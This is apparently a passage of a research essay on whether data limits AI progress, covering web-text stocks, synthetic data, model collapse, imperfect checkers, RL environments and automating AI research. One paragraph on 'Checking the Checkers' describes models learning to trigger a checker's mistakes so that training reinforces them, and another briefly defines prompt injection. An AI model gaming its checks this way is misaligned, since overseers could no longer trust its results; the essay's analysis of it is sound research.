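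They also measure performance differently. A model that trains on textbooks instead of random web pages should answer exam questions better, but it may be no better at predicting random web pages. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), and in replies to comments on it, that better data therefore improves benchmark scores but hardly changes loss on a fixed body of text. The 22,000-fold estimate is based on text prediction, so it may leave out most of the contribution of better data.

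Byrnes sorts progress into five categories:

- improvements to the core learning algorithm
- techniques that let models handle longer texts
- tuning for particular hardware
- better data
- changes that efficiency does not capture well, such as training models to reason

He thinks the core algorithm has improved by less than 10× since 2018, not counting the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He also thinks the gains from hardware tuning can't keep multiplying, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity.

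As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's benchmark performance for about $73, compared with the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests the 600-fold saving could come from a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from hardware tuning and 8 from better data. He guessed these factors, choosing them so that they multiply to the right total, and says he has no experience training language models.

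| Evidence | Period | Measure | Gain from data | Gain from other software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-and-corpus experiment | 2019–2025 | Ten benchmarks | 12× | 3.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on text | At most 3×, from other studies | 3,360×, mostly extrapolated |
| Byrnes on nanochat | 2019–2026 | A set of benchmarks | 8× (a guess) | 12.5× (a guess) |

An exchange under Byrnes's post shows how hard it is to separate the effects of data and algorithms in real models. A commenter noted that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two families of 2023 open models on one benchmark using about a tenth of the computing, and took this as a sign of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher had also trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Without an experiment, either explanation could be right.

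In some cases, progress can't be clearly divided between data and training methods. As another commenter pointed out, RL environments and the methods for training on them are useless without each other. This makes all of these estimates less informative about the last two years, when much of the progress came from RL. Ho's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about 10× more computing, but he found too little public data to work out a trend.

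Data probably supplied at least half of the efficiency gains in pretraining since 2019, at small scale and on the benchmarks people used. The share could be much lower in the largest runs, where nobody outside AI companies has done the experiment. Still, it is large enough that forecasters should not attribute the whole trend to research on algorithms.

### How much public text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much human text developers could train on, updating a 2022 paper of the same name. They estimated that the indexed web holds around 510 trillion tokens (95% interval 130–2,100 trillion), based on the number of pages in Google's index (about 250 billion) and the average page length. They judged that only 10–40% of this text is good enough to use, and that training on the good part several times is as useful as having two to five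 times as much of it. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and the typical size had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use the whole stock of human text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. The date depends on how much developers "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text than the training budget alone would justify, to make the model cheaper to run. The stock would last until 2027 if developers used five times as much text as usual for a model's size, but only until 2025 if they used 100 times as much.

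In an earlier forecast, from 2022, the group wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They later raised their estimate of the stock about fivefold, because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could work better for training than books and scientific papers. They raised it by another factor of two to five because of evidence that models can train on the same text more than once.

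The 2024 forecast is harder to check, since companies reveal little about their training data. At 2.4× a year, the largest training sets would have reached about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, released in April 2026, on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. That is below the trend and about a ninth of the estimated stock. Other companies may use far more. The September 2026 experimenters write, without giving a source, as if companies train frontier models on hundreds of trillions of tokens, which would be roughly the whole stock. DeepSeek also had to filter out automatically generated web pages, so the human part of the web may be growing more slowly than the web as a whole.

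Davidson thinks that progress in 2025 would have been faster with more high-quality web text, but that RL kept the overall pace up. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that pretraining could keep improving for a while after new text runs out. Developers could train larger models on the same amount of text, which would bring gains equivalent to about 100 times more computing before they levelled off. The group also estimates that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens of text and its video to about 1,350 trillion, but it is less clear how much these would help a language model.

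These are all estimates of quantity. Most of the available human text is writing about tasks, so doubling it would do little to help a lab that lacks records of how people run a factory or choose an experiment.

### Repeating text and spending more computing on it

When new text is scarce, developers can train on the same text more than once. A 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and others, which Villalobos and colleagues rely on, found that repetition could make up for losing as much as three-quarters of the text. The benefit starts to fade after about four passes through the same text.

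In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tried to get as much as possible out of 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing. With standard settings, too many passes over the text made predictions of new text worse, because the models began to fit the peculiarities of the training text. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls a model's numbers towards zero. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one.

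Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which helped more than training one larger model. They extrapolated to an unlimited number of models, each of unlimited size, and estimate that the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. They also compressed eight models into one and kept 83% of the benefit, so the final model need not take much compute to run.

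*q0* (2026) takes this further, with hundreds of passes over the same text. Its method saves many versions of a model during training and learns which combination predicts best. Some of the most useful versions were not the best individually. The method was 12.9 times as data-efficient as its baseline by loss, and 16 times by benchmarks.

These are large gains, but 200 million tokens is less than a millionth of the estimated stock of text. Kim and colleagues predict from their trends that the improvement will last as datasets grow, but somebody would have to test this at a far larger scale. The methods also use more computing to make up for limited text. This helps a company that keeps buying chips, since Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. It would help less in a software intelligence explosion, because every extra pass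 over old text would take scarce computing away from experiments.

How much filtering is worth doing also depends on the computing available. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a random sample of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the sample. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters (adjustable numbers) did best on the raw sample if they trained for long enough. Even adding web pages with their words in random order helped the larger models, presumably because such pages still show which words occur together.

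If this holds at larger scales, the 12-fold gain from newer text in the September 2026 experiment would shrink for large models. The usable stock of text would also be larger than Villalobos and colleagues assumed, since they discarded most of the web as too low in quality. But Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a raw pool of 240 trillion tokens might start to beat filtering only at about 10^30 FLOP, which is 10,000 times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. A lab with a fixed stock of chips could not get near that, so good filtering would still matter for it.

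### Whether the trend depends on better data

On the quantity of data, Davidson argues that software progress means getting the same capabilities from less computing and less data, so a forecast that extends the trend in software progress does not assume that data will grow. He adds that a lab can use the same data in each of its experiments, so running more experiments does not require more data.

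This is right about the amount of text in a training run, but developers achieved part of the reduction by choosing that text from ever larger pools. A filter that keeps 2% of its input needs 50 tokens of raw text for every token it keeps, so preparing a smaller training set can take more data overall. A closed-off lab would keep its raw pool and could filter it again in better ways, but each improvement would leave less useful text to find.

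How much this matters depends on whether improvements in data would stop or merely become more expensive. Ho explains that forecasters summarise the prospects for an explosion in one number, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total amount of software research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, and published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Suppose that r has been 1.5 and that two-thirds of the gains came from better data. If data stopped improving altogether, r would fall to 0.5, and automated research would not set off an explosion.

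Davidson accepts this kind of calculation for computing. He says that if progress were half as fast without larger training runs, r would halve, which could very plausibly block an explosion. He does not apply it to data, because he expects data to keep improving above the human-quality ceiling, though with more resources. If the extra resources needed were the same at every step, r would not change. But they may keep growing as AI moves further beyond human experts, and past trends can't show whether they will, because those trends come almost entirely from below the ceiling. As indirect evidence, Davidson notes that data in many fields has already been getting closer to the ceiling, and if software progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

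Automated research could also speed up the work on data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this point about the September 2026 experiment, and the experimenters agree that it is compatible with their results. Much of the past improvement in data came from trying a different filter or mixture of sources, training a small model on the result and measuring its score. Automated researchers could do this far more often than people do, without any new information from outside. Ho similarly suggests that better RL environments might be enough to drive an explosion in AI progress, and he notes that limited computing power may constrain this kind of progress less. So even if data accounted for a large share of past progress, a closed-off lab would not necessarily stall. The experimenters doubt that the lab's material would be enough, since it can only go so far by selecting from a fixed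 set of text.

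## What models can learn from data that machines produce

A closed-off lab could do more than select from old text, because its models can write new text. How much this helps depends on where the information in the new text comes from. A model that rewrites a web page can explain the contents more clearly, but it cannot add a fact that neither the page nor its own training contained. A model that attempts thousands of proofs and keeps the ones that a proof checker accepts may find a theorem that nobody knew. AI companies use both methods.

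### Rewriting and generating text

The simplest synthetic text is a rephrased document. A developer asks a model to turn a web page into an encyclopedia article, a list of questions and answers, or a maths problem with a worked solution. Developers do this on a very large scale. According to DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow*, the company paired more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens with 10 trillion web tokens to train Arcee AI's Trinity models.

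In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters to find out when such text helps. Models trained only on rephrased web pages learned no faster than models trained only on the original pages. But when the training set was large, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on the original pages. Textbooks that a model wrote from a few keywords gave clearly higher loss than web pages when used alone, and they helped less than rephrased text when mixed with web pages.

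*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for mixtures when testing small models on 12 benchmarks. A model trained on good ordinary web text averaged 13.8 points. A model trained only on web pages rewritten as tutorials averaged 12.3, which rose to 14.3 when half the training text was original. For pages rewritten as maths problems, mixing made almost no difference (15.2 against 15.3).

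Part of the reason is that models write more uniformly than people do. Niklaus and colleagues asked several small models to turn web pages into maths problems. Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly in the sample they read, but in a larger sample more than three-quarters of its documents began with the same word. SmolLM2, an open model from Hugging Face, gave complete solutions only 68% of the time, yet models trained on its more varied output did better. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that developers need a variety of rewriting methods to keep benefiting when they train on trillions of tokens. Adding original web text restores some of the missing variety. Niklaus and colleagues found that this helped most on tests of everyday common sense, where models trained on rewritten text did poorly.

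The two studies disagree about the best mixture. Kang and colleagues put the best share of rephrased text at about 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60–80% synthetic text. Differences in what they measured may explain much of the gap. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict human text, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmark questions, which resemble the question-and-answer documents their models had written. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data in the format of the test.

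Niklaus and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from using a generator with more than 1 billion parameters to write training text, and Kang and colleagues found none beyond 8 billion. If rephrasing mainly passed on the generator's knowledge, bigger generators should have done better. So the benefit seems to come mostly from putting the source's contents in a form that is easier to learn from. Rephrasing can also make useful training data out of text that a filter would discard. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality training set with rewritten low-quality pages, the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0.

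A lab can get only so much out of each page. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) reused the 200 million tokens of web text from their earlier work on unlimited computing. Rephrasing every document 32 times helped as much as having 1.48 times the original text, and further rephrasings would probably have added little. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations of how each piece leads to the next helped as much as having 1.8 times the text, and the gain was still growing. The model that wrote the rephrasings and explanations had itself trained on vastly more text, so some of the improvement may have come from that training, but Kim and colleagues give reasons for thinking that most of it did not.

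### Model collapse

Many people have doubted that AI can learn from its own output because of an effect called model collapse. The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024). In the paper's setup, a developer trains a model on human text, has it write a new dataset of the same size, and trains a second model only on that dataset. The second model writes the dataset for a third, and so on.

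When each model learns from text written by the previous one, rare words are the first to disappear. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 words of the original text, and each model writes 10,000 words for the next. There is a 37% chance that the first model's text will not contain the word. If it doesn't, the next model has no example of the word and will hardly ever use it, so the word is unlikely to return. The same thing happens to unusual facts and styles, and after many generations the models produce only a narrow range of text. Further errors may build up because a model is too simple to represent the text it learns from, or because the training procedure does not find the best version of the model.

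Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Training it on Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Later generations trained only on the previous model's text, and their perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse. The loss was minor when each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles.

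Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They repeated the experiment with small models that wrote children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each new set of stories replaced the last, but stayed as good or improved slightly when each new set was added to all the earlier ones. For image models, accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it. They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that the error grows without limit if data is replaced but stays below a fixed bound if it accumulates.

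OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so machine-written text does not by itself make models collapse. The damage comes from discarding the original data and training each new model on the previous one's output. A sealed lab would keep its original datasets, so it could easily avoid the worst of this damage.

Some researchers remain more worried. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse. Part of the disagreement is over the word "collapse", which some researchers use for any loss compared with real data and others use only for a decline that continues from one generation of models to the next. Kang and colleagues saw no decline with rephrased text, although their synthetic textbooks did some of the harm that pessimists had predicted. But they trained only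 one generation of models on synthetic text, so they could not observe a decline over several generations.

*Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption, draws on the pessimistic studies of recursive training to estimate that AI produces new information at only 8% of human quality. This estimate is a poor guide to a lab that checks its data before training on it, though it may apply to a web that fills up with unchecked AI text.

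Models trained on synthetic data perform much better when the data has been checked. In an experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unchecked synthetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, which had been trained on only one-fiftieth as many examples. When a perfect checker selected the synthetic examples, accuracy nearly doubled.

### Where new information comes from

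A model can learn something new from its own output only if something selects among the outputs. A proof checker accepts or rejects proofs, a test suite does the same for programs, and the rules of a game determine who won. With more time to think, a model can also try several approaches to a problem and drop the ones that lead to contradictions. Rephrasing involves no such selection, so it only makes existing information easier to use.

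A model can learn something new from data generated inside a sealed data centre, even though a standard theorem of information theory holds that processing data cannot increase the information in it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that such theorems assume an observer with unlimited computing power. The rules of chess fit on a page and in principle determine the best move in every position, but no real player can work it out. A chess program that has played millions of games therefore contains knowledge that its programmers lacked, although all of it follows from the rules. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

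Machine-produced data helps a lab answer questions whose answers follow from information it already has, such as whether a theorem is true or a program works. It does not help the lab learn facts that depend on the outside world, such as the customers' choices in Reed's argument about markets.

A perfect checker can extract a fully correct training set from the output of a model that is usually wrong. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a set of maths problems and gets 10% right. Training on all the attempts would be useless, since 9,000 are wrong, but the checker discards those and keeps the 1,000 right answers. After training on them, the model might get 20% right, and the next round would need half as many attempts per correct answer.

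Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also passes 10% of the wrong ones. It keeps 1,000 right answers and 900 wrong ones, so only 53% of the training set is correct. In general, if the model is right with probability *p* and the checker passes a fraction *f* of wrong answers, the correct share is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Attempts that are right | Attempts needed per right answer | Correct share, perfect checker | Correct share, checker that passes 10% of bad answers |
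|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 100% | 91% |
| 10% | 10 | 100% | 53% |
| 1% | 100 | 100% | 9% |

A checker that works well on easy problems is nearly worthless on hard ones, which are the problems a lab most wants to learn from. Making more attempts does not raise the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the model is right 1% of the time and the lab wants a training set that is 90% correct, the checker can accept no more than about one in 900 wrong answers. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relationship and warns that very large numbers of attempts can make the training set worse, because it fills up with answers to problems the model can hardly ever solve, and most of those answers are wrong.

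A second checker with the same error rate would reduce the 900 wrong answers to 90, and the training set would be 92% correct. That works only if the two checkers make different mistakes, and AI judges tend to make the same ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models as checkers of one another's answers on nine kinds of task. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker of a different family, because a model tends to accept reasoning that resembles its own. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic. A sealed lab that used a single family of models would therefore have weak checks wherever it lacked a formal checker.

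The example also assumes that the checker's mistakes are random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect checkers in RL and concludes that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it occurs. Random mistakes mostly slow learning. But if a model can learn to trigger a mistake, training reinforces whatever triggers it, and real progress may stop or reverse even if the mistake was rare at first.

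A model repeatedly retrained on output that a checker has accepted gradually comes to reflect the checker's judgments. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image model on 500 handwritten digits, then repeatedly retrained it on its own images, keeping only those that an outside checker accepted. After 40 rounds, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. The checker had supplied information about the missing images by accepting or rejecting each generated one. Yi and colleagues also proved, for a simple statistical model, that this process converges on the information contained in the checker. If the checker is biased, early gains level off and may reverse.

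*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds the same pattern across the field. It ranks checkers from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and finds that self-improvement has worked best where the checker is strongest, as in code and mathematics, and less well elsewhere.

### What cheap checking has achieved

DeepMind's AlphaZero showed in 2017 how much a model can improve when its results can be checked perfectly. It used no human games. For each move, the program searched through possible continuations, and its neural network then learned to predict the move the search chose and the game's eventual winner. As the network improved, so did the searches that relied on it. The rules of the game supplied all the feedback, and AlphaZero became stronger than any human player. But board games are narrow and have fixed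 rules, so for years people could reasonably doubt that the method would work on open-ended problems.

Mathematical results from 2026 make that doubt much harder to sustain. In January, the mathematician Daniel Litt rated current models at about the level of a contest problem. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, his assessment was obsolete four months later. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine calls this disproof the first historically significant proof by an AI model, though people substantially improved on the result within weeks. A few days after the announcement, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus settled nine more of Erdős's problems.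 It wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten major open problems, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Several are in theoretical computer science. One result shows that even approximating the closest vector problem is hard, which matters for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Another is about quantum games. Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on that problem as a graduate student, he writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026). The same month, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpoge used Anthropic's models to prove that the Euler equations, which describe the flow of a fluid without friction, can break down. They checked the proof in Lean, according to Scientific American.

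These results are good evidence that AI can do better than the best human experts without data from deployment. Conversations with the companies' customers may have helped to train the models, but they probably didn't contain the solution to a problem that had been open since 1946. The models combined existing human mathematics with a lot of computing, and a sealed lab would have both.

The results are weaker evidence about other kinds of work. A mathematical problem fully specifies what counts as a solution, and people had already written these problems down and decided that they were important. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but it cannot confirm that the theorem is worth proving or, as Gupta and Joshi note, that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Chen and colleagues treat choosing what to evaluate as a separate obstacle that better checkers do not remove.

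### How companies build RL environments

Outside mathematics, a lab usually has to build the checker as part of an RL environment. For example, to teach a model to repair accounting software, engineers set up a computer with a copy of the program, realistic files and the tools the model may use. They write instructions for the repair and a test that scores the result. Then they run existing models on the task to see whether the repair is possible and whether a model can pass the test without doing it.

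The task also has to be the right difficulty. In a widely used training method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, none is above average and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all of 16 attempts about 19% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, it will fail all 16 about 85% of the time. As models improve, existing environments become too easy to teach them anything, so builders must keep making harder ones.

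Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) roughly estimates that a long attempt at a difficult software task might use $0.10 to $1 of computing. Training on the task might take 100 to 1,000 attempts, so the computing would cost $10 to $1,000. A company could reasonably spend a similar amount on building the environment. With $1 billion, which the largest AI companies could already afford in 2025, it could buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

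Builders report that money does not limit their work. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that the work is heavily limited by human expertise. His company makes environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Designing good tasks takes people who are very good at such attacks, and few are available to hire. If a company tries to go too fast, he says, "you'll just produce slop." McIntyre has a commercial interest in saying that good environments are hard to make, but his account fits with that of Mechanize, where a single environment can take an engineer a week.

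AI could do much of this work itself. Redwood Research guessed that engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environment, so a model would have to complete day-long tasks at least 80% of the time before it could do the job mostly alone. Redwood Research expected that in about 2028, but models have since improved quickly, so it may happen sooner. Redwood Research also expected models to help people for some time before replacing them. AI will probably take over the programming before it takes over the expert's part, which is to know what good work looks like and how a bad solution might pass for a good one. The shortage of experts should matter much less in fields where models are already better than the experts, such as parts of mathematics.

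### Above the human-quality ceiling

To get data above the human-quality ceiling, a lab would have to construct it.

One way is to use the many problems that are easier to set than to solve. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but finding the two primes from their product is very hard. Similarly, a model can introduce a subtle fault into a large working program, and a repair can then be checked against the original. Davidson notes that human experts already build environments in which models learn to do better than people. The experts only need to be able to recognise a better result, not produce it themselves.

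Models can also learn through iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, a model produces better answers than it could give immediately, by thinking for longer or dividing the work among many copies of itself. In the distillation step, the lab trains the model to give those answers immediately. The lab then repeats both steps with the improved model. AlphaZero was trained this way, with search as the amplification step.

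Without an outside check, training a model on its own majority answers reinforces whichever answers it already tends to give. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time. If it answers each question five times independently, the majority answer is right 68% of the time. If training raises the model's first answer to that accuracy, the next majority is right 81% of the time. But on questions where the model starts out right only 40% of the time, the same procedure lowers its accuracy to 32% and then to 19%.

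Thinking for longer can do more than voting, because a model can find a contradiction, or run a program and see that it fails, and so have a reason to change its answer. But in tests by Lu, Teehan and colleagues, models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking their own work, which suggests that a model's own judgement is a weak check. They suggest that recent models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find.

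Generating better data also takes computing. As the table above shows, a lab needs 10 attempts per right answer when the model succeeds 10% of the time, and 100 when it succeeds 1% of the time. Transformer reports guesses that companies already use about 20% of their computing to generate data. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips would hardly grow, so a shortage of good data would become a shortage of computing. Davidson expects this to slow progress when AI passes the human level, but not to slow it further after that. His view is plausible for tasks with an exact checker, since a proof is not much harder to check when a superhuman system wrote it. It is less convincing for work that people have to judge, because their judgments become less reliable as the work moves further beyond their own abilities.

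### Whether trained skills carry over

If training on mathematics and code made a model better at everything, a lab could train it only on the few subjects where answers are easy to check. Some companies hope for something like this. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-assisted mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies see combining machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence.

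The evidence so far is thin, but most of it suggests that gains from machine-produced data are narrow. If skills learned through RL continue to carry over as little as Davidson thinks they do now, automating AI research may require separate data for most parts of the work. His forecast for the wider economy relies on learning methods, rather than skills, carrying over. In 2025, Redwood Research guessed that a rumoured advance by OpenAI in checking mathematical proofs would improve software engineering by less than three months of ordinary progress. Experiments with synthetic text also show narrow gains. Models trained on web pages that Niklaus and colleagues had rewritten as tables with questions scored almost 19 points higher on a test of finding answers in a text, but were slightly worse at predicting how everyday situations continue.

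A more direct test would be to train a model without data on one subject and measure how much skill it still had in that subject. For example, a company could remove everything about cyberattacks and see how well the model could break into computer systems. If the model still had most of the skill, that would support Davidson's view that skills carry over well between related kinds of computer work.

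But hacking is close to ordinary programming, so the result would be little evidence about more distant kinds of work. A better test for the data dispute would leave a more distant subject out of the training data, such as everything about hospital administration, and measure how well the model could run a ward.

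## Whether AI research supplies its own data

Labs can observe AI research as it happens, unlike hospital work, and Davidson relies on this in his article for Forethought. If models are bad at a research task, a lab can study how they fail, have other models write careful demonstrations, and build tests and RL environments for it. Human experts can help until fairly late in a software intelligence explosion. Davidson is less confident about the period before models match human researchers. Labs have plenty of data on code but much less on research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying.

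### What each step of research would need

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would reason better if it saw more mathematics near the end of pretraining. She has to decide whether the idea is worth any compute, design a fair comparison, write the code and keep the training runs going. Then she has to explain the results and decide whether to run a larger trial or try a different idea.

The table lists the data that could teach a model each step. Companies do not publish what records they keep, so the entries on what a lab holds are partly inference. The success rates are OpenAI's estimates for its agents, models that use software tools to work through a task on their own. They come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) and two news accounts of it, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*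 and the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Step | Data that would teach it | Does a lab hold it? | When success shows | OpenAI agents' success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Many ideas, each with its eventual result | For ideas it tried, seldom for those it rejected | Weeks to months | No figure |
| Design an experiment | Past plans, with colleagues' corrections and the results | Mostly | Days to weeks, though some flaws never show | No figure |
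| Write the code | Programs with tests | Yes, in bulk | Seconds to hours | 43% for research infrastructure, 29% for training and test environments, 25% for the software that runs finished models |
| Run it | Logs of runs, their failures and the repairs | Yes, but few from the largest runs | Minutes to weeks | 79% for monitoring runs, 35% for launching them |
| Interpret the results | Analyses that later experiments confirmed or refuted | Partly | After the next experiment | 58% for analysis |
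| Decide what to do next | Choices, and what the alternatives would have brought | Hardly ever | Months, or never | No figure |

OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, explains how the company makes such estimates. An AI classifier reads the records of each session and judges whether the agent succeeded. It excludes tasks whose outcome it cannot determine, which probably removes many of the vaguer ones. According to iXBT, OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved.

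Agents do not always do best where checking is fastest. A computer can test whether the software that runs a model is fast and gives the right output, yet agents succeeded at only a quarter of such tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that models will do very large software tasks when the result is easy and cheap to check and the work needs few new ideas. Its forecasts for tasks without those features are much lower, which suggests that both conditions are needed.

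The 29% success rate at building training and test environments matters most for the data question, because it means agents can't yet keep up the supply of these environments without people.

### Code and research judgement

Labs already collect large numbers of records of agents doing research. According to iXBT, by October 2026 OpenAI's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5. At that rate, a company with 1,000 researchers would collect records of about 1.4 million agent-workdays a year.

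Some of these records also contain human judgement. OpenAI found that a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Each intervention shows where an agent was going wrong and what a skilled researcher did about it, and the company gets this information without paying extra for it. A lab that had automated all of its research would no longer get this information.

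The records contain little about choosing a research direction, however, because researchers rarely delegate that. Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning. The company's post-training and safety researchers said people came up with all the main ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ones. Staff still think they are better than the models at picking promising directions, though one doubted this would last long.

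A lab could produce some of the missing data on purpose. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which models predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. A lab could give a model thousands of such pairs, test both ideas in each pair, and reward correct predictions. If testing each idea took one training run of 10^20 FLOP, testing 10,000 pairs would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 2% of a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP. If each run took 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of a frontier run, testing the same number of pairs would take as much computing as 20 frontier runs.

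A lab can afford to teach a model which ideas work in small models. Some ideas work only at large scale, and examples of those are very expensive to produce.

### What researchers said in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Possible limits on automating AI research came up in 16 interviews. Computing came up in 11 and data in five. One scientist at a leading AI company saw no limit "other than maybe data", which the scientist thought sets the ceiling on self-improvement.

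Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was validation, since a model can easily produce ideas but has to discard the bad ones. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas models learn what is typical in their data. If that is right, more records of ordinary research would not help much.

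The five-to-eleven count is weak evidence of what AI researchers think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% agreed to an interview. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The sample therefore leans towards people already interested in the subject. The first author alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and a second reader might have counted differently. The interviewers asked about constraints in general, so the 20 participants who did not mention data may not have thought of it. The interviews also took place before most of the automation that the companies reported in 2026.

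### Clusters and chips

Some parts of AI research involve more than software. A large training run uses many thousands of chips, and chips, cables and cooling systems fail. Chan and colleagues note that the people who monitor such runs rely on rules of thumb and intervene as problems arise. The lab records all of this, but it observes few complete runs. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October 2026. At that rate, an agent would see about one full-sized run a month, while it could practise repairing code thousands of times a day.

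Each run lasts long enough to produce many small incidents, which may be why agents already monitor runs well. Rare decisions, such as whether to restart a run that has begun to go wrong, are harder to learn. Reed's point about clusters the size of a small city applies mainly to these decisions. A company could have agents practise on smaller clusters, but some faults appear only at full size.

AI labs have less access to the data needed to make chips. Chip design is largely software work, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) mentions that AI has already improved circuits in production chips. But the know-how for manufacturing chips is in the factories, which AI companies mostly do not own, and the faults in a new process appear only after the factory has made chips with it. An AI could not get that data by reasoning alone. A software intelligence explosion could start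 without it, on existing chips, but the lack of it could limit how far the explosion went.

### How far companies have automated research

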